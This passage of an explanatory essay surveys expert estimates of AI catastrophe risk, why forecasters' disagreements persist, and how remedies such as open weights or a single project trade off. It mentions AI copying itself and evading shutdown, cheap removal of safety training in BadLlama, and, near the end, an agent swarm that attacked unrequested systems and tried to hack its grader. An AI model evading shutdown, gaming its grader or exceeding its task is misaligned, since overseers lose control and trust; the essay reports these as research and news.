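The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% worried about alignment and control, which many people would count as part of the same fear. The team filed the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under a separate category, safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) Malicious use could mean anything from a phone scam to an engineered virus, and few people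 said which they meant. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Even so, existential risk and alignment together account for at most 7.4% of the answers, which is still a small minority.

Researchers' fears about AI were related to what they expected it to become. About half thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of that group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely as those who agreed to worry about hype.

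The researchers in the UCL survey were much more optimistic about AI than a panel of risk specialists might be. About 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Yet two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' real-world effects, which is close to the Delphi panel's view of developers' responsibility.

### A request for probabilities

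The best-known earlier survey dates from October 2023. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, invited everyone it could contact who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%.

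Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure is a typical estimate of how likely this outcome is, while the UCL team's 3% is the share of people who put it first. The same person could contribute to both results, just as a homeowner might put the chance of a serious fire at 5% and still worry more about damp.

When AI Impacts asked about concern instead of probability, its results were more like UCL's. It described 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked lower.

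Survey respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI would do exactly what its users asked, even if they had wanted something else. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

### How wording changes the answer

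AI Impacts randomly gave people different versions of some questions, which shows how wording affects the answers. One version asked how likely AI advances of any kind were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. Logically, the second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome. But the two sets of answers were similar, with 47% of people giving at least 10% in the first version and 51% in the second. That difference was just enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

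Other differences were much larger. People who estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans gave, on average, a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

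Estimates of the risk of catastrophe depend just as much on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median estimate for a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity was only 1 to 5%, depending on how fast AI advanced.

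### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

Several researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, objecting that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that respondents had to assume in some of them that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped write the reply to the 2023 letter calling for a pause, pointed out that AI Impacts had left the main AI ethics conferences out of the survey.

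Some critics also distrusted the survey's funding. AI Impacts got part of its money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on the dangers of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues have a more basic objection, that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

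People worried about AI may be more likely than others to answer such a survey, a concern that Katja Grace, who led this one, addresses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. To prevent this, the team mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and offered people $50. About 15% of those contacted took part, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

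That is a strong answer to the charge that committed activists produced the result. It also lends some support to Dietterich's doubt that most people were analyzing the risk carefully, since a figure from someone who can hardly remember thinking about a subject may be little more than a guess. Dietterich's complaint about assumptions is weaker, because the three questions specifically about extinction didn't include the assumption that human-level machines would arrive, and respondents gave similar answers to them.

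It is harder to rebut Van Erven's objection that someone who fears a rogue AI will kill everyone and someone who fears a permanent dictatorship might both answer 10%. Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to other terrible outcomes.

Grace also thinks the UCL survey has weaker methods. Only about 4% of the people invited are in its results. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts every survey that someone started. Grace found no sign that the team had checked whether people who didn't reply held different views. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

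### How the choice of people changes the answer

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much the sample matters. Before an event at Harvard University, attendees answered almost the same extinction question that AI Impacts had used. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers. Small changes in wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about extinction probably also worry about it more than most.

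Safety specialists also give high figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in the field, surveyed the people due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Individual answers ran from 5% to 95%.

The group agreed more about where to put money and effort. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power. The average response leaned slightly towards putting less into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting in more. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas that most needed a large increase, while more chose advocacy and policy work.

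One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their shared outlook and had promoted essays arguing for more work on human takeovers. The critic argued that presenting the results as agreement among the field's leaders mostly drew more attention to views that were already prominent, and guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. A second critic said a representative meeting would need groups such as MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers, and suggested inviting the strongest dissenters from each.

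The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people who worry about it. They replied that guests' votes had soon determined which essays got the most attention, and that many guests had probably answered the survey before reading the essays.

The objection weakens the result on human takeovers more than the finding that probabilities varied widely. Inviting like-minded people makes a group look more united than the whole field, which can explain why 43 people wanted the same thing. Such selection can't easily explain why their views on catastrophe ranged from unlikely to almost certain.

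### What the surveys can establish

Grace's main defence of asking experts for guesses is that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The AI Impacts survey is strong evidence against that claim. The UCL survey doesn't weaken that evidence, because its team asked people what worried them most, not what they thought was possible.

The surveys are a poor guide to how likely a catastrophe is. AI researchers know how the systems work, but few have a record of accurate forecasts, and their answers differ so widely that most must be wrong. Their predictions have also quickly become outdated. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove a publishable theorem, which seems odd now that AI models solve open research problems. Saeri and colleagues' panel is more recent, but it finished in the same month that, by Willison's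 account, models began to write generally correct code by default.

These surveys also don't show how many experts believe in each pathway. To find out, a researcher would have to ask people for their reasons as well as their estimates, as Field did on a smaller scale with 111 experts.

There is better evidence that experts share some priorities. In 2023, 70% of the researchers AI Impacts asked wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, up from 49% in 2016. The UCL team distrusts the focus on extinction, and the Delphi team recruited risk specialists, yet both found wide support for holding AI's creators responsible. Because their samples and outlooks differ so much, the two teams are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

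Support for a priority doesn't necessarily extend to a particular action. In the same 2023 survey, only 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. The balance may have changed by November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Three years of rapid progress could have changed many minds, but different wording could also explain some of the difference.

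## Why the disagreement lasts

Experts have published their estimates of AI risk, and their reasons, for years without moving closer together. A theorem from 1976 sets out when reasonable people who share their estimates should converge, and its conditions help explain why AI experts haven't.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people reason correctly, have the same prior for an event, and have common knowledge of their posteriors, those posteriors must be equal. A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The posteriors are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

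Two people who have seen different evidence can come to agree without showing it to each other. Aumann's example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every degree of bias is equally likely. Each person tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage on Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

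The proof starts with the set P of all situations compatible with what the two people commonly know. The first person's information divides P into separate cases. Since that person's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, in every case, so the probability of the event across the whole of P is also q₁. By the same reasoning, it is q₂, the second person's estimate. The event has only one probability across P, so q₁ = q₂.

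Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. In a version with cards, someone draws A, B, C or D, and Ann and Ben estimate the chance that it is A or D. Ann learns only whether the card is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. Ben learns only whether it is D. Suppose it is A. Ann's estimate is 1/2, Ben's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his. As far as he knows, the card could be C, and then Ann would think it might be D, in which case Ben would be certain. If they announce their estimates, they come to agree. When Ben says 1/3, Ann learns that the card isn't D. If she still says 1/2, Ben can rule out C and move to 1/2 as well.

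### Where the conditions fail

Of the conditions in Aumann's theorem, AI experts come closest to meeting common knowledge, since many have stated their estimates in public. But the people in the theorem also trust each other to be honest and to reason well. An expert who thinks a rival is exaggerating to win funding or has never understood the argument learns little from the rival's estimate. Experts may also be estimating the risk of different catastrophes.

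The condition about priors is harder to meet. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people given the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann saw that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other do disagree about probabilities. He thought the evidence inconclusive, since these people might suspect each other of a systematic bias, such as ignoring unpleasant information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any one member can act alone, also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic.

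It matters in practice which condition fails. Aumann pointed out that methods for reconciling people's estimates, such as the Delphi technique, make sense if people are indirectly exchanging information, but not if they have different priors. Saeri and colleagues' panel still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe after three Delphi rounds. That could mean the experts had different priors, or only that three rounds of written comments were too few.

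### Two months of structured argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether more discussion reduces disagreement. It paired specialists with superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-range questions, and rewarded them for persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

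Some readers objected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, so the institute organised a smaller, more intensive project. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in full in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and later published the work in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

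The project ran through April and May 2023 with 22 people. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Most of them joined through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, or through the wider effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent where both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a long series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

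Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

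Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each group ended by listing the other's best arguments in much the form the other group would have used. The notable exception, which a reader pointed out in the comments, was that the sceptics left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A sceptic who missed that claim could know all the other arguments and still not understand why the concerned group was alarmed.

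The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the result may exaggerate how stubborn experts are in general. Scholars in other fields report more changes in belief. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

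### How to measure a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events before 2030, and the group made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each of these, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer should change one person's view (its value of information) and how much it should narrow the gap between two people's views (its value of discrimination).

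Both measures need a way to say how far apart two probabilities are. The one the team used is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no event, the divergence of a new probability q from an old probability p is:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero when q and p are equal. It also treats a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as more important than simple subtraction would suggest, which suits people whose estimates are tiny. Let U be the existential catastrophe and C the possible crux. The value of information is the average divergence between a person's present belief about U and the belief they would hold once they knew the answer to C:

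VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If AI does this, she will raise her risk estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, the divergences between her new and old estimates are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so this question provides about 2% of that value. That was a good score in this project. Many questions scored zero, as in a Forecasting Research Institute example where Eve puts the risk at 3% whether or not a deadly cyberattack happens first.

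For two people with estimates a and b, the team measured the gap as D(a, b) + D(b, a). The value of discrimination is the gap now minus the average gap they should expect after learning the answer:

VOD = gap now − [w × gap if C + (1 − w) × gap if not C]

Here w is a compromise between two people's estimates of how likely C is. Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive result means that the two should end up closer together, and a negative one means further apart.

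One real pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, considered whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and would move to 0.22% on a yes or 0.196% on a no. Yael put it at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% on a yes or 19.4% on a no. Their disagreement score is 0.493 now and would become 0.696 on a yes or 0.401 on a no. Their combined estimate of the chance of a yes is 22%, so the average later score is about 0.466. Knowing the answer should therefore remove about 5% of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point of the gap between their forecasts.

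### What the cruxes explained

No other question due by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap between the camps more. The table gives each camp's median probability of a yes and the median expected change in the gap on that question across all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Narrows by 5.4% |
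| A robot run by AI assembles a complicated model car | 20% | 5% | Narrows by 2.8% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | Narrows by 2.1% |
| Developers disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Narrows by 2.0% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15% | 2% | Narrows by 1.4% |
| International agreements halt AI research for six months | 5% | 3% | Widens by 1.5% |
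| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Widens by 1.6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | Widens by 2.0% |
| The world economy grows over 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 2% | Widens by 5.3% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | Widens by 10.3% |

Even the answer to the best question would leave the camps far apart. The main effect would come from a "no", which would lower the concerned camp's median estimate from 25% to about 23%. A "yes" would raise the sceptics' median estimate tenfold, to 1%, but sceptics thought that answer very unlikely.

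Some popular topics of debate were poor cruxes. Whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030, or whether the US government would require tests before companies deploy AI, made no difference to the median person's estimate of the risk in either camp. Even an impressive event can barely change the dispute. AI has since solved open research problems in mathematics, which both camps thought unlikely by 2030. Yet the median sceptic had expected to put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel problems and 0.10% if it didn't, while the median concerned participant had expected to put it at 20% if it did and 24% if it didn't. Many of them evidently didn't think that getting better at mathematics would make AI more dangerous.

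Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For sceptics, this was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group, whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would halve their estimates. That would lower the median concerned participant's own estimate from 25% to 6% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this is mere deference, because people who change their minds have probably seen evidence that would also persuade those who respect their reasoning.

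Low scores were partly inevitable. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't, without contradiction, see more than a 10% chance of going above 1%, because that alone would bring the average above 0.1%. Events before 2030 also leave 70 years of the forecast period remaining. There may be better questions than these. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes another way to look for them, which produced 75 candidates from interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters.

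People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. One question was whether AI would kill people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar version, the median was 17%, lower than if the incidents didn't happen. Concerned participants also tended to predict that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered them because politicians had started to take AI seriously. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, and with only 11 people in each camp, much of the ranking could be due to chance.

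### Where the camps came closer

Both camps thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would be better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought that for a long time there would be important tasks only people could do, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

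Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen because of AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group put most of the risk before 2100 (35%), with 3% in the following century and 1% after that. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods.

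The longer period explains only part of this convergence. Even for outcomes before 2100, the concerned group's estimate was more than 150 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe alone, but less than five times theirs for the broader set. Much of the original gap was therefore about whether AI would kill practically everyone rather than do terrible damage. Several sceptics also found their own low figures alarming. One called both a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity "too damn high".

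The remaining disagreement looks a lot like a difference in priors. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require a long series of unlikely failures. The concerned group started from what happened to other species after more intelligent ones arrived, and thought humanity would need many unlikely successes to survive. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

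Past events can't easily settle who chose the better starting point. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is no such group of past cases for extinction by AI. Without one, the concerned group relied more on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary thought this was unavoidable for anyone predicting a break with history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is an excuse for making them, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters was a strong sign that it was wrong too. The second reader also suspected that safety researchers had more reason to be biased, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history.

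### Checking the tournament against events

The Forecasting Research Institute has since tested whether either side's short-range forecasts were more accurate. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with what had happened by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by then. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, those 38 questions covered subjects as different as carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI.

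Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, while specialists had given it 24.6%. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

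This makes it harder to dismiss the specialists on the grounds that superforecasters have better judgment. It also weakens a common reason for scepticism, that AI will progress too slowly to become dangerous enough by 2100. Sceptics who relied on that reason should now be somewhat more worried.

Someone who misjudges when AI will win a medal can still be right that it won't kill everyone, so such a mistake doesn't show that the specialists were right about extinction. The sceptics in the later project also had other reasons for their low figures, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places. Nobody knows how well accuracy over three years predicts accuracy about 2100. Most research on forecasting skill covers political events less than two years ahead.

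### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Superforecasters are not AI researchers, so their resistance might reveal little about why AI researchers disagree. Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts provides more direct evidence. It found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. While 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which is central to MIRI's case. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

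Field took this to suggest that people who want to communicate AI safety should begin by explaining its basic concepts. That is good advice if ignorance causes low concern. But concern could also lead people to learn the concepts, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Or something else could cause both, such as enjoying abstract arguments or having friends in the safety community, which might make a researcher more likely to know the terms and to worry. A single survey isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

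Other evidence suggests that unfamiliarity explains at most a small part of the disagreement. If everyone in Field's survey answered both questions, at least 57% must have agreed that researchers should be concerned without having heard of instrumental convergence. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk as the whole sample. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent two months on the arguments and could explain instrumental convergence, but still finished with a risk estimate of 0.12%. One of them raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence after a discussion, but later lowered their overall estimate for other reasons.

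The arguments might still affect machine learning researchers, who could respond differently from superforecasters who had already rejected them once. A better test would be to teach the ideas to a random half of a group of researchers and compare the two halves some months later. If concern rose only in the half that was taught, Field's advice would have much stronger support.

### Whether to move or hold firm

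If two experts still disagree after discussing a question, each has to decide how to respond to the other's opinion. Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they have equally good evidence on a question and are equally good at judging it. There are two main philosophical views on what peers should do when they disagree.

One response to disagreement is to move towards the other person's view. In David Christensen's example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, neither has a good reason to think that the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration reasoned like this and doubled a very low estimate, to only 0.02%, because most people's estimates were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds".

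It isn't obvious how far to move, though. The ordinary average of the two camps' final estimates, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues used for cruxes, gives about 1.7%. A single number also doesn't show how little anyone knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong it is that it won't. Two experts with very different estimates might both answer "weak" to both questions.

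The other answer is to hold firm. Thomas Kelly has argued that what people should believe depends on the evidence itself as well as on who believes what. If one friend has added up the bill correctly, the other's mistake doesn't make that total wrong, but the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure.

People can also hold firm because they don't regard the other person as a peer. Adam Elga pointed out that people who disagree about a large question usually disagree about many related ones too, and so have grounds to doubt each other's judgment in general. This fits the two camps well. A sceptic known as Gus said of the alignment researchers that "they seem to think very differently to me", and so he wasn't sure that a change in their views should affect his own. But disagreement alone is a weak reason to dismiss someone's judgment. The tournament's short-range questions are a more independent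 test, and the two groups did about equally well on them, so each has a reason to give the other's judgment at least some weight.

Experts can keep arguing for their own estimates of the risk while accepting that policy should take other estimates into account. For example, a safety researcher who puts the risk at 20% can keep working on the reasons for that figure and still accept that a government should plan for a range that includes the sceptics' estimates. If everyone adopted the average instead, fewer people would develop the best case for either side, and the field might take longer to find its mistakes.

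## Why remedies for one danger can worsen another

A remedy for one AI danger can worsen another. Publishing a powerful model, for example, stops a few companies from keeping it to themselves but also makes it available to terrorists. Experts who fear different catastrophes can therefore oppose each other's proposals on safety grounds, even though they agree that AI is dangerous. They did so publicly in late 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down.

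### What each remedy is for

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It is the most direct remedy for a takeover by misaligned AI, and some of the same techniques teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But alignment research does little about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every system obeyed its owner. It might also help someone seize power, because they would need AI soldiers and officials that reliably follow orders.

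In outside testing, people who don't work for the developer look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Incident reporting requires companies to disclose what has gone wrong. Both make it harder to hide a wrong goal or a secret loyalty, though someone still has to act on the findings. They could also make racing worse if they show a company that its rival is close behind, as happens in a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

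Pacing slows the development of frontier AI, and a pause or ban stops it. Either gives safety researchers, vaccine makers and legislators more time. A country that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, so some people want an international treaty that binds all the main developers. These measures delay AI that could replace soldiers and officials, but they also give governments more say over who may build it.

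Societal resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, for example by stocking vaccines or using hospital software that staff can repair quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, favour this approach because it doesn't depend on predicting which danger is real. Releasing model weights widely is meant to spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few organisations from controlling it.

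The table shows each remedy's likely direct effect on each pathway, assuming the remedy works as intended. "Mixed" means the remedy could plausibly help in one way and harm in another.

| Remedy | Misaligned takeover | Biological or cyber attack | Seizure of power | Gradual disempowerment | Racing and war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Help | Help | Harm | No effect | No effect |
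| Outside testing and incident reporting | Help | Help | Help | No effect | Mixed |
| Pacing in one country | Help | Help | Mixed | Help | Mixed |
| Pause or ban in one country | Mixed | Help | Mixed | Help | Mixed |
| International treaty to halt or slow AI | Help | Help | Mixed | Help | Help |
| Single international project | Help | Help | Harm | No effect | Help |
| Societal resilience | Help | Help | Help | Help | No effect |
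| Wide release of model weights | Mixed | Harm | Help | Mixed | Harm |

Many of these entries are debatable. MIRI would say that no amount of resilience helps against a superintelligence, and that nobody could use a superintelligence to seize power anyway. The Delphi panel expected a package of sensible measures to lower all 24 risks it rated, but a package can do that even if some of its measures work against each other.

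### Open weights spread power and help attackers

A company that keeps a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) private can refuse dangerous requests, ban a customer who keeps asking about viruses, and repair a safeguard that fails. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for the copies that other people run on their own computers. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

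Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can take the model back, which is why people who fear a coup want companies to publish them and people who fear misuse don't. A president can't cut off an opposition newspaper's AI if the newspaper runs it on its own machines. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because so much then depends on those companies' defences.

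How widely open weights spread power depends on who has the computers. A newspaper with one server and a government with a million chips could run the same model and still have very unequal power. An attacker designing a virus may need only one copy and a lot of patience. Open weights may therefore help a lone attacker more than they help citizens resisting a state, at least with models that are very good at biology. The case for publishing the weights is much stronger when a model can't add much to what an attacker could find in a library.

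A national ban on open weights would also have a limited effect, because an attacker could download a Chinese model as easily as an American one. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Chinese companies offer powerful models, often more cheaply than American ones, and that President Xi Jinping has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

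Developers can reduce the conflict by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. Their models resisted long attempts to train them on the missing material, but could still use it when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Leaving the material out would therefore slow an attacker who doesn't know what to look for more than one who does.

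### A single project ends the race and concentrates power

Frontier developers race because each expects the others to keep going. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a drastic remedy, moving all frontier development into a single project under several governments and banning it everywhere else. With no rivals, the project could spend as long as it liked on safety. Spies would also have fewer places to steal a model from.

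But whoever controlled the project would control the world's only advanced AI, and no rival could expose or resist an attempt to seize power with it. Hadshar and Davidson raised this objection in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), which considers merging only the Western efforts. They also noted that such a merger might not end the race with China.

Two people can agree on exactly what the project would do and still disagree about whether to build it. Suppose both think it would halve the risk of an AI takeover and triple the risk of a permanent dictatorship. Asha puts those risks at 20% and 2% today, so for her the project would lower the total from 22% to 16% (10% plus 6%). Bruno puts them at 1% and 2%, so for him it would raise the total from 3% to 6.5% (0.5% plus 6%). Asha should support the project and Bruno should oppose it, although both are trying to prevent a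 catastrophe.

The project could be less dangerous if its rules required several governments to approve each new model and let outside inspectors check for secret loyalties. However, governments with vetoes could deadlock, and a frustrated member might leave and restart the race. Bruno might prefer an international halt, since there would then be no powerful AI for a dictator to use.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

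By the summer of 2026, pacing had support inside the AI companies, and more than 1,000 of their employees had signed an open letter about it. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why he now thought investing in safety was no longer enough. One was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

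The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

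Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
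3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

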